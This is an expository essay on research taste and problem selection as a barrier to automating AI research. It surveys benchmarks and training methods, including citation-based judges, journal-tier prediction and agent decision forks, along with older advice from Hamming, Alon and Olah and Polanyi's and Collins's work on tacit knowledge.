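# Research Taste and Problem Selection as a Barrier to Automating Research

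## What research taste is and how it differs from technical skill

Research taste is the judgment a researcher uses to make open-ended decisions about which problems deserve work, which experiments to run, and which results matter. Researchers recognise it in good colleagues but find it hard to teach. Whether AI can acquire it has become a practical question, because AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments in AI research, while people still mostly decide what the research is about. How much of research AI can take over, and how soon, depends partly on the answer.

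*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI systems' research judgment, includes a sample task that illustrates such decisions. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Every language counts equally, although the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has forty hours on one graphics processor and can run only one experiment at a time.

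The researcher could start by filtering out spam and navigation menus, testing how often the Zulu pages can repeat before repetition stops helping, or checking whether the default training settings suit this mix of languages. The budget covers any of these, but hours used on one are not available for the others, and the instructions don't rank them. In the exchange that accompanies the task, the first run was simple. It gave all nine languages equal shares, which meant going through the Zulu pool more than four times, and it used no filtering and only default settings. This run was unlikely to win, but was meant to give later runs a baseline to beat.

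### The parts of research taste

Problem selection is the part of taste used to decide what to work on. Experimental taste is used after that, to design experiments and read their results. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) calls these strategic and tactical taste, and compares them to picking a mountain and choosing how to climb it. In the nine-language task, somebody else has already decided that multilingual training data was worth forty hours of computing, so the task involves only experimental taste.

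Designing an experiment is largely a matter of making sure the result can be interpreted. If the researcher filters the text and rebalances the languages in the same run, and the score improves, nobody can tell which change helped. Interpreting the result also takes judgment. Suppose the average error falls, but the nine separate scores show that the whole gain came from Zulu and that German got slightly worse. The filter may have removed useful German pages, or the German difference may be too small to mean anything. The researcher has to decide whether finding out is worth another run.

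Research taste includes knowing when to stop, both for a line of experiments and for a whole problem. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah (2021), who studies the inner workings of neural networks, lists attachment to one direction among the ways taste fails. He says people often land on a problem by circumstance and then find it hard to move on. He suggests setting aside a week or two every year or two to list the most promising directions and ask which one you would pick if you were starting from scratch. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Uri Alon (2009) describes a stage of a project he calls "the cloud", when experiments stop working and all the assumptions seem wrong. Researchers sometimes find a new problem at this stage that is more interesting and more feasible than the original goal, and Alon advises pursuing it. Neither Olah nor Alon offers a test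 for distinguishing a dead end from a temporary setback.

Writers use "taste" to mean different things. Olah defines it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Jason Wei, in *Practicing AI research*, also ties the word to choosing a topic, and treats experiment design and execution together as a separate skill. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition covers problems, experiments and interpretation, though their test leaves out problem selection. So a claim that an AI system has or lacks good taste may be about only one of these abilities.

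### Taste and implementation

Implementation is the technical work of writing code, running experiments and fixing errors. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, a 2021 interview, Olah distinguishes taste from technique, which he compares to a chemist's handling of vials and pipettes. In machine learning, he says, the equivalent is training models, programming well and managing distributed computer systems. He thinks taste is probably harder to develop. John Schulman, in *How to do research*, a guide for people entering machine learning, ranks the ability to choose the right problems above raw technical skill. These are the opinions of successful practitioners and are not based on measurements.

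Still, the distinction is easy to see when a project fails in a way that better programming could not have prevented. Suppose the researcher in the nine-language task spends all forty hours testing whether long German documents should come before short ones. The code has no bugs, every run finishes, and the results show precisely that the order makes almost no difference. The researcher then has no budget left to remove the menus that still fill the Zulu text.

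*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found something similar in AI systems. It tested six language model agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, to work through a task in many steps, reading the outcome of each step before taking the next. Each agent read recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper. The same two AI systems then coded all the experiments, so that an agent's weak programming would not affect how its ideas performed. Three AI auditors checked whether each experiment was sound, meaning valid and faithful to its plan, and the same three models later assessed whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

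Experiments from GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, were sound as often as those from GPT-6.1 Sol. But only 38% of Luna's sound experiments gave the reviewers a readable answer (for, against or mixed) to the question being tested, compared with 74% of Sol's. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used only seven papers and Sol was itself one of the three reviewers, although the reviewers did not know who had proposed each experiment. Poor coding is still unlikely to explain a gap that large, because both percentages include only experiments that had passed the same check for soundness.

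### Older advice on choosing problems

Scientists were giving each other advice on research taste long before AI. The best-known example is *You and Your Research*, a 1986 talk by Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs. He wondered why so many friends there who worked at least as hard as he did had so little to show for it, and he blamed misapplied effort. He noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors closed got more done in the short run, but ten years later they seemed to be working on slightly the wrong problems. He admitted that he could not tell whether the closed doors caused this or resulted from it.

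Hamming counted a problem as important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it. He therefore excluded time travel, teleportation and antigravity, even though they would have enormous consequences. In his account, great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind while they wait for a way to attack them, and drop everything else when they find one. He also passed on a story, which he could not vouch for, that physicists at Berkeley had data that would have revealed nuclear fission but had not analysed it because they were busy building more equipment.

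Hamming conceded that many such pursuits fail, but a scientist does not need many successes to do great science. That is true only if projects vary greatly in value. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few very large values make up much of the total. In an invented example, a researcher has time for ten of a hundred possible projects, of which ninety-nine are worth 1 and one is worth 100. Picking at random yields about 20 on average. Carrying out every project 10% better adds 2, while doubling the chance that the big one is among the ten adds about 10. This shows why people who believe in heavy tails care so much about selection.

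Alon plots research problems by feasibility, which is roughly the expected time to finish, and interest, which is the increase in knowledge the project should bring. A researcher can rule out any problem that another beats on both measures. The remaining problems form what optimisation theory calls the Pareto front, where a more interesting problem is always less feasible. The right choice among them depends on the person. A new graduate student needs an easy problem for early encouragement, while the head of a new laboratory may want a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects. Alon does not let his own students commit to a problem until three months have passed.

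The chart makes comparison more orderly, but somebody still has to estimate how easy and how interesting each problem is. Alon warns that problems that look easy on paper are often hard in reality. He treats interest as personal, and suggests asking which problem you would work on if you were the only person on earth. An outsider, human or machine, would struggle to check a researcher's estimate of interest, even after the work is done.

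### Learning taste from substitutes

Testing whether a research idea is good often takes months, so a researcher gets this feedback only a few times a year. Olah sees this as the basic reason taste is hard to develop, and most of his exercises are ways to get feedback faster. In one, researchers list ideas and have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10. In another, researchers who once had an idea that someone else later published compare the result with what they expected.

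The mentor's rating is a measurable proxy for research value, as are citations, conference acceptances and benchmark scores, and all of them can mislead. Olah's notes include a reply from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah saw a good deal of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since people who defied their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

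AI developers gather similar proxies, often through pairwise comparison, in which a judge picks the better of two items. This is often easier than giving each item a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, scoring each model by how often it agrees with experienced researchers about which proposal is better. Comparisons like these can also be used to train a reward model, which learns from many judgments to score new work. In reinforcement learning, an AI system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and adjusts so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. Using a reward model to supply the scores is a way to train taste, but the trained system is liable to learn the reward model's mistakes.

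### Why taste could become the limit

AI has already taken over much of implementation but less of the decision-making about direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while the AI made most of those about how to do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher. By September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, it had built an automated "intern" that carries out well-defined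 research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled person several days.

Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This is evidence about what the companies delegate, and they may have reasons to let humans set the agenda whatever their systems can do.

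The argument that taste will become the limit starts from the amount of computing that experiments need. In the earlier example of forty hours of processor time, if each training run takes two hours, the project has time for twenty runs. If writing the code for a run once took a day and now takes ten minutes, the project finishes weeks sooner, but it still has only twenty runs. Without more hardware, the way to learn more is to choose those runs better. Jaffe and Sherburn express this as a compute multiplier. A researcher who needs half as much computing as a colleague to reach the same score has a multiplier of 2, which is as useful as doubling the computing available for experiments.

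How much research taste matters depends on the field. Checking a formal mathematical proof takes a computer little time, so a system working on proofs can make many wrong guesses without wasting much. Training a large language model ties up thousands of chips for weeks, so a wrong guess wastes far more. Fields where experiments take few resources still need problem selection, since somebody has to decide which theorems are worth proving.

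Researchers hold four main views on whether AI systems will get past this limit. Some see taste as a skill of prediction that a system can learn from expert judgments and records of what worked. Sceptics reply that research gives too little feedback, too late, and that much of what good researchers know is tacit, meaning that they have never written it down and perhaps cannot fully state it. A third group accepts that AI can do excellent work within a paradigm (the shared problems, methods and standards of a field) but doubts that it can found a new one. A fourth expects taste to matter less and less, because a system that can try enough ideas in parallel does not need to choose well among them.

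## The view that taste is a prediction skill that can be trained

A researcher who picks one experiment over another is predicting that it will turn out better. Often somebody can check the prediction later, at least roughly, by seeing whether the experiment worked and whether other researchers took up the result. People who think AI can acquire taste argue that taste is mostly skill at such predictions. They say human researchers improve by guessing, seeing what happened and adjusting, and that a language model can do the same with far more examples. A researcher who learns the outcomes of four predictions a year, in line with Olah's estimate of a few, would see 160 in a forty-year career, while one training set from 2026 has more than 700,000.

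One objection to training taste is that research feedback is sparse, late and often misleading. *Reinforcement Learning, Agency and Taste*, a 2026 essay by a mathematician and Anthropic's model Claude, argues that people also learn from poor feedback, acquiring literary taste, mathematical aesthetics and scientific judgment from noisy and partial reactions to their work. According to the essay, they build an internal sense of what looks promising, and outside feedback only has to keep that sense roughly accurate.

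The essay is less hopeful about present training methods. It compares a child who chooses her own science project with a child whose teacher assigns her one, and suggests that the second child learns only how to carry out projects. Language models, like the second child, spend most of their training on tasks that others have chosen.

### Learning from pairs of papers

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as the feedback. Each example is a pair of papers on similar subjects from about the same time, labeled to show which has more citations. In one pair from July 2025, a paper on Group Sequence Policy Optimization, an algorithm for training language models, has more citations than a paper on Self-Foveate, a method for generating varied instructions to train such models on.

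The usual way to learn from such labels is to have a model score each paper and then look only at the difference between the two scores. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that difference into a probability that paper A is the better one:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. For one pair, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual winner. Suppose a model scores the optimization paper 1.2 and the other paper 0.7 (these scores are invented). The gap of 0.5 means a 62% chance that the optimization paper wins. It did win, so the loss is 0.47. If the other paper had won, the loss would have been 0.97. Training then widens the gap, and at a gap of 1.5 the probability is 82% and the loss is 0.20.

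Scientific Judge, the model that Tong and colleagues trained, learns from the same kind of label in a different way. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, writes out its reasoning, and answers A or B. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The model makes eight attempts at each pair, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. If six are right and two are wrong, training pushes the model away from each wrong attempt three times as strongly as it pushes the model toward each right one. If all eight are right, the pair adds nothing to training because every reward equals the average.

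With either method, the label records which paper won but not by how much. Tong and colleagues kept a pair if the papers were at least 8 citations apart and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations therefore gets the same label as a pair with 2,000 and 12. If research value is as heavy-tailed as Hamming's advice assumes, a researcher cares far more about telling the second pair apart.

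### What a model can learn from citations

Tong and colleagues drew 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers that appeared through 2024. About 83% of the pairs are in physics. They tested the trained models on 1,000 other pairs with wider citation gaps. They showed each pair in both orders, because language models often favour an option for its position. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

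Training raised the score of a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from 69.7% to 82.7%, and that of a model with 4 billion from 58.1% to 77.3%. However, GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6% overall and did better than Scientific Judge on computer science. A strong model seems to already have much of the ability that training on the labels provides.

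A judge could do well on this test by recognising famous laboratories or fashionable topics, so Tong and colleagues built two further tests. The first has 541 pairs in which both papers are by the same computer science professor, from the same quarter of the year and on the same narrow subject. The second has 245 pairs whose titles and abstracts are close in meaning, according to a separate language model. Training still improved the two main models by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so neither the author's name nor the broad topic can explain all of the gain.

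A model might have read about a paper's success during its original training. On 2025 papers, the larger model improved from 71.7% to 83.1%, and the gain was about as large for papers from September to December, after the underlying model's release. Training also raised accuracy on reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference from 76.8% to 88.5%, though that test was fairly easy because it used only papers from the top and bottom tenths of the scores. Transfer to biology was weaker. On 160 pairs, training added 5.6 points to the larger model's accuracy and 3.1 to the smaller one's.

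A citation count measures how often later authors refer to a paper, and as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, some influential papers get few citations at first. A more basic limitation is that the judge reads abstracts of finished work. An abstract usually gives the main result, so the judge predicts how a community will receive a result that already exists, while a researcher choosing a project doesn't have the result yet. Projects that failed and never became papers don't appear in the data.

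### From judging ideas to proposing them

Tong and colleagues then used Scientific Judge as the reward model for a second system, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper's title and abstract and writes eight ideas for follow-up work. Scientific Judge compares every pair of ideas, 28 in all, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

After training on 4,000 papers, the larger Scientific Thinker beat its untrained version on 81.5% of test papers, by majority vote of three other language models. The win rate was still 73.0% when Tong and colleagues replaced Scientific Judge with an untrained model, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what Scientific Judge had learned from citations. Nobody ran any of the proposed experiments, and the three models voted on which idea would get more citations.

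*TIGER* (2026) trains idea generators on one researcher's preferences. It adds neutral rewriting and separate quality checks to stop polished wording from earning a high reward.

### Learning from journals' decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations as a label. Citations build up over years, depend partly on a journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and are unknown to reviewers when they judge a submission. Gong and colleagues instead labeled each article by the journal that accepted it.

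Gong and colleagues had a theoretical reason for this choice. Peer reviewers agree with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance, yet journals as a whole sort articles into fairly stable levels of quality. They infer that a field has standards that no single reviewer can fully state. If so, written instructions won't convey those standards to an AI reviewer, but thousands of past decisions might.

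Experts sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. For each article, Gong and colleagues prepared a short research pitch that gave the question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. They then fine-tuned small language models (trained existing models further on specific examples) to predict the journal's tier from the pitch. The loss is calculated as it is for pairs, so a model that gives the correct tier a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51.

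The most detailed test, in management, used 4,479 training examples and 120 test pitches from articles dated after June 2025. Random guessing would score 25%. Eleven of the strongest general-purpose models available in March 2026 averaged 31.1%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6% by majority vote, and the best fine-tuned model reached 59.2%. The other seven fields had no human panel, and the best models there scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

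The comparison with experts is less one-sided than it looks. Each pitch received only about three expert ratings, and the 41.6% excludes 31 pitches with tied votes. But more ratings might not have helped, since 174 junior researchers, who supplied about 21 ratings per pitch, reached 40.8%. The experts also had to guess from a summary where each article was published, without the methods and results that the journals' reviewers had seen.

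The general-purpose models did badly partly because they misused the tiers. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which was stronger, GPT-5.2 High chose correctly 78.7% of the time. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 84.3%, up from 76.0% before fine-tuning. The models could already pick the better pitch fairly well without fine-tuning, so much of what fine-tuning taught them may have been where the field draws the lines between tiers.

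The lines between tiers move over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new management pitches, while the same kind of model trained on recent data scored 58.3%. The older model put about 50% too many articles in the top tier. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising competition for places in the best journals, and they expect such models to need regular retraining.

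They also tried rewarding a model for correct answers after written reasoning, and it reached only 40.3%. They suggest that putting a holistic judgment into words makes it worse. But the same general method worked well for Tong and colleagues, who had a simpler task and about 160 times as many examples, so the low score may be due more to this set-up than to the nature of taste.

A journal tier measures where an article was published, so, like citations, it leaves out every idea that editors rejected everywhere or that a researcher abandoned. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may also inherit a known bias in peer review towards incremental work. A model may also learn which subjects the top journals favour without learning to judge quality. Gong and colleagues respond that models without fine-tuning score close to chance, and that they would score higher if surface cues revealed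 the tier. But fine-tuning could be what teaches a model to use those cues.

### Whose taste the model learns

Citations and journal decisions combine the choices of many people. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI agents anticipate what a research community will work on next. It treats a match between a proposal and the community's later work as agreement with the community, not as proof of merit. A proposal that matches nothing could be a valuable direction that the community missed.

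Individual researchers also disagree with one another. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of proposals. Two of them made opposite choices on some of the same pairs. Fan and colleagues scored every proposal on six qualities, such as novelty, generality and depth, and estimated from 15 choices how much each researcher valued each quality. Two researchers might agree on which proposal is more striking and which is more widely useful, but still prefer different ones because they value those qualities differently.

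This method scored 0.693 on new choices (the share it predicted correctly, with more weight on choices the researcher was sure about). A language model given the same 15 choices and asked to predict the rest scored 0.479. A general version of the method, which used no information about the individual researcher, scored 0.680. With seven researchers and ten test pairs each, the difference between 0.680 and 0.693 is too small to mean much. Researchers clearly disagree, but using 15 choices from each improved predictions little over the general version.

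### Learning from what happened next

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) took their labels from the outcomes of work that AI agents had already done, not from opinions about research. They looked for decision forks, which are points in a task where an agent could go two ways and the record shows which way worked out better.

Some forks come from two attempts at the same task that were similar up to a point and then diverged, with one succeeding and the other failing. Others come from a single attempt in which the agent took one approach, hit a failure, and finished the task with another. In both cases the model under test sees the task, the record up to the fork and the two options, but not what happened afterwards.

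In one question, an agent has to repair a language model with a corrupted table of word representations. The corruption raised the model's average prediction error from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent has noticed that the numbers in the table are much smaller than in a healthy model. It can test a finer range of factors for scaling the whole table back up, or it can retrain the table on ordinary text while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In the recorded runs, retraining lowered the error to 7.38, while rescaling lowered it only to 10.15, even though the small numbers had made rescaling look promising.

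Pan and colleagues started from 4,657 possible forks and kept 502 as questions. Four language models helped filter out questions that were too easy, meaning all four could answer from the wording of the options alone, or too uncertain, meaning the four didn't all agree with the label after reading the full record. Two human reviewers later judged a sample after seeing the outcomes, and their preference matched the label in 170 of the 172 judgments where they had a clear one. Of the 502 questions, 390 come from software engineering and 112 from machine learning research.

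The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 59.7% of questions correctly, averaged over the two domains. As in the citation test, a model has to choose correctly with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Sol was mostly not guessing when it erred, since it chose the worse option in both orders on 156 questions and changed its answer with the order on only 54. Consistently choosing the worse option is less surprising for the forks from single attempts, where a capable agent had already found that option attractive enough to try.

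Another language model, with access to the right answers, estimated how much more an observer at each fork would need to see before the better option became clear. Average accuracy across the 14 models fell steadily as that evidence lay further in the future.

| What would make the better option clear | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already in the record | 158 | 62.3% |
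| Several hints already in the record | 219 | 42.9% |
| The first result after the decision | 56 | 31.5% |
| A completed check or more extensive work | 69 | 21.0% |

The last row is a problem for the claim that taste is prediction, because researchers most need taste for those decisions. When the decisive fact is already in the record, careful reading is enough. But some of the late forks may have been impossible for anyone to predict at the time. Pan and colleagues don't report how well people do on these questions before seeing the outcome, so it's unclear how far 21.0% falls below what good judgment could achieve.

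More thinking time didn't help much. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest changed Sol's accuracy by −0.2 points and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2, which is within the margin of error. Luna's accuracy on the research questions rose from 43.8% to 54.5%, but there are only 112 of them. Both models wrote the most reasoning on the forks with the latest evidence, where they were least accurate.

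### Training with hindsight

Pan and colleagues then tried to train this kind of judgment. They expected a model trained only on the one-letter answers to memorise them, so they used two copies of Qwen3.6-27B, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives the question and the option that worked, and uses this hindsight to write out reasoning that leads to that option. The student receives only the question. It is then trained by distillation, which adjusts it to give the possible next words about the same probabilities as the teacher does at each step of the teacher's reasoning.

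The student's accuracy on engineering questions from tasks it had not trained on rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, slightly above the 46.7% scored by Claude Opus 5, a much stronger general model. So the student had learned something that applied beyond its training tasks, although Pan and colleagues didn't train or test it on the research questions.

They also tested whether better choices lead to better work. The student wrote advice for a separate coding agent on 41 software tasks, and the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. With advice that was right at every fork, the success rate was 39.0%.

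This test shows that good advice helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Pan and colleagues had found the forks in earlier runs of the same 41 tasks, so the student never had to notice that a decision was coming or think of the options. The advice also told the agent to test its work before submitting it, which may have helped on its own. And the test didn't compare the student's advice with advice from the untrained model, which would have got some of the forks right too.

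The label in this work measures which of two approaches did better when an agent tried them. That is closer to research value than a citation is, though one attempt can succeed by luck. It doesn't measure how approaches the agents never tried would have done, or whether the task was worth doing. All of this concerns experimental taste, or its counterpart in engineering. Labels of the same kind for problem selection would cost far more, because somebody would have to fund two rival research programmes and then wait, perhaps for years, to see which turned out better.

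## The view that research gives too little feedback and leaves too much unwritten

Sceptics can accept that taste involves prediction and still doubt that research outcomes and published papers contain enough to train it.

### Recognition that takes decades

A training label has to be based on an outcome, and in research the outcome can arrive very late. Bibliometricians call a paper a sleeping beauty if it gets few citations for years and then suddenly gets many. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for this pattern in 22 million papers. One of their clearest cases is the 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. By their measure, its citations began to rise sharply only in 1994.

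To calculate the delay, they draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year. They then add up, over the years from publication to the peak:

(citations on the line − actual citations) / (actual citations, or 1 if there were none)

Suppose a paper has no citations until it is ten years old and then gets 20 in one year. A straight line from zero to that peak rises by 2 citations a year, and the yearly gaps between the line and the paper's actual citations add up to 90. If the 20 citations had come at age two, the total would be 10. The Einstein paper scores 2,258. A 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to points, was rarely cited until 2002 and scores 3,978.

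Among the 1,000 most extreme cases, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. A 1977 paper by Zachary describing a small social network went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted that network as a standard test for methods of finding communities. A judge in 1977 would have had to foresee a field that barely existed to see the paper's value.

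Most papers don't behave like this. Ke and colleagues found no sharp line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, but the vast majority had low scores, and nearly 90% had already passed their peak and fallen sharply. Van Raan (2015) reports in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* that a deeply neglected paper's chance of ever waking drops steeply the longer it sleeps. Early citations are therefore a fair guide to most papers but not to a few very influential ones, and misjudging those few matters a lot if research value is heavy-tailed.

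Peer review gives faster verdicts, but reviewers often disagree and sometimes miss the value of something that many laboratories soon want. In late 1969 a Canadian defence laboratory submitted the first paper on a new kind of gas laser. A referee rejected it as not particularly interesting, according to *The TEA Set*, sociologist Harry Collins's (1974) study of laboratories that tried to copy the laser.

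### How many projects it takes to recognise good judgment

Even a prompt and accurate outcome says little about one choice, because luck and execution also affect it. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two researchers choose projects, and the average value of the first one's projects is 1. The second chooses 20% better, so her average is 1.2. Project values vary widely, with a standard deviation of 3 for both. The usual formula for the number of projects needed from each researcher is:

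2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference in averages)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 3 and a difference of 0.2, the test needs about 3,500 projects from each researcher. A laboratory that finishes 50 projects a year would take 70 years to complete that many for one researcher.

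Comparing logarithms of the values makes the test easier, because a few huge successes no longer dominate the result. If the values are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the logarithms is about 1.52 and the difference between the researchers is 0.18. The number of projects needed falls to about 1,100 each, or 22 years. But this assumes that better selection raises the value of small and large projects by the same 20%. If the second researcher's advantage comes from occasional enormous successes, taking logarithms reduces the weight of the results that set her apart.

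Records of past projects also show outcomes only for the options that researchers chose. When a laboratory considers five experiments and runs one, a model trained on its records can learn to choose as the laboratory does, but not whether one of the other four would have been better. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an essay in an investor's newsletter, gives the example of a laboratory that never uses cryo-electron microscopy because it doesn't have the microscope. A model trained on that laboratory's decisions could learn to treat the technique as rarely worth using.

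### Which decision deserves the credit

A long project contains many decisions but usually has one final result. In reinforcement learning, working out how much each decision contributed to that result is called the credit assignment problem.

In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reconstruct the decisions behind 599 machine learning papers from the saved versions of each project's code. The median project had 15 recorded decisions about methods or experiments, and the longest had 205.

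Suppose, for simplicity, that every decision contributes equally and independently to how well a project turns out. With 15 decisions per project, it takes about 115 projects to detect that a given decision mattered, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before. With 205 decisions, it takes about 1,600. Real decisions are harder to separate because they affect each other. For example, a well-designed experiment adds little if the question is poor. A system that rewards every step of a successful project will also reward the mistakes in projects that succeeded by luck.

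One way to reduce the problem is to judge steps separately. JetBrains Research (2026), part of a software company, developed Step Rejection Fine-Tuning to learn from coding agents' failed attempts. An agent that fails may still have read the right files and written sensible tests, and those steps are worth learning from. Judging steps separately works best when somebody can tell that a step was right without knowing how the project ended, which is much harder for a decision to spend three months on one hypothesis.

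### Shorter loops, earlier signals and pooled results

Improvements are easier to detect with small experiments. If the standard deviation of the experiments' value equals the average, detecting a 20% improvement takes about 390 experiments per researcher. If each experiment took an hour, a hundred machines could run both researchers' sets in eight hours.

Air Street Press describes a mobile robot in Liverpool that ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, using earlier results to choose each new batch. It found catalyst mixtures six times as active as those it started with. People had already chosen the goal and the ten ingredients or conditions that the robot could vary, so its experience could improve its experimental taste but not its problem selection.

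Some fields cannot shorten the loop this way. Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative.

Even so, a researcher can often learn something before an experiment ends. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can forecast the rest of a training run from its first fifth. They used 682 real runs and gave each model the start of the curve, the run's settings, a description and parts of the code. Compared with assuming the curve would stay where it was, GPT-5.6 Sol cut the error by 66% on smooth loss curves. The best curve-fitting program, which used only the numbers, cut it by 62%. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, the best language model cut the error by 43% and the best curve-fitting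 program by 13%.

Some of this skill comes from knowing how training works. In one set of runs, a code change took effect only after the part that Sol and Claude Opus 5 had seen. They read a description of the change and put all 36 pairs of runs in the right order. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point would have been right 46% of the time.

None of the methods could reliably tell from the early part of a run whether it would later fail. Zhao and colleagues also found that, when AI agents worked on research tasks, a single agent's early progress predicted its final score no better than assuming it would make no more progress. Even an accurate forecast of the loss doesn't show whether the experiment was worth running.

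Another way to deal with scarce feedback is to pool results. Adding the results of related runs to the prompt cut the models' error on loss curves by 39%. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on public logs, and it matched the best large model on those curves, though not on rewards. One model can also learn from the runs of thousands of agents. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analyses 24,008 runs by 21 models on a single set of AI research tasks, and at that scale 3,500 attempts per group is ordinary.

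But pooling outcomes doesn't shorten the wait for them, since a thousand agents that each start a ten-year research programme will all get their answers in ten years. Copies of the same model are also likely to choose the same options, so their pooled record would contain few outcomes for other options. Slow cases remain the weak point, as they were for Pan and colleagues, whose models did worst when the deciding evidence was furthest in the future.

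### Knowledge that researchers can't put into words

The argument about unwritten knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes his best-known summary, from his book *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi held that people know some things only by relying on them while attending to something else. For example, a researcher who glances at a training curve and suspects a fault is thinking about the run, and may be unable to list the features of the curve that caused the suspicion.

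Polanyi thought that choosing a problem depends on this kind of knowledge. In a passage from the same book, reproduced in *more Meno*, he describes seeing a problem as seeing something hidden. The researcher senses that scattered facts belong together before understanding how, and the problem is good if that sense is correct. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, he adds that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry.

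This is a serious objection to programming a computer with written rules of taste. It has less force against language models, which learn from examples. They write grammatical English although nobody has fully stated the rules of English grammar. Gong, Li and Zhou assumed that taste could be learned the same way when they trained models on journals' decisions without giving them written standards. But a model can learn this knowledge only if the examples contain some trace of it.

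Collins's study of the TEA laser, a type of gas laser, suggests that the know-how research depends on often goes unrecorded in the published literature. The device was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Collins interviewed researchers at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, even when these included internal reports. Laboratories learned through visits, phone calls and people who changed jobs, and some still failed after a visit.

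Secrecy was only a small part of the reason. The laboratories with working lasers did not fully know why they worked. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible. Collins estimated that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours, because two other laboratories had built working lasers with cruder electrodes. One, also British, had filed them roughly to shape, and the other, in America, had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

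Most of this knowledge is technique, so the TEA laser supports the argument about taste only indirectly. Collins's later study of sapphire crystals, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), bears on taste more directly. A crystal's quality factor measures how slowly it stops vibrating. For about 20 years, a group in Moscow had reported quality factors of up to 400 million for sapphire. Nobody in the West had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures. A Glasgow group visited Moscow, worked alongside a Russian physicist in Scotland, and finally measured more than 100 million in June 1999.

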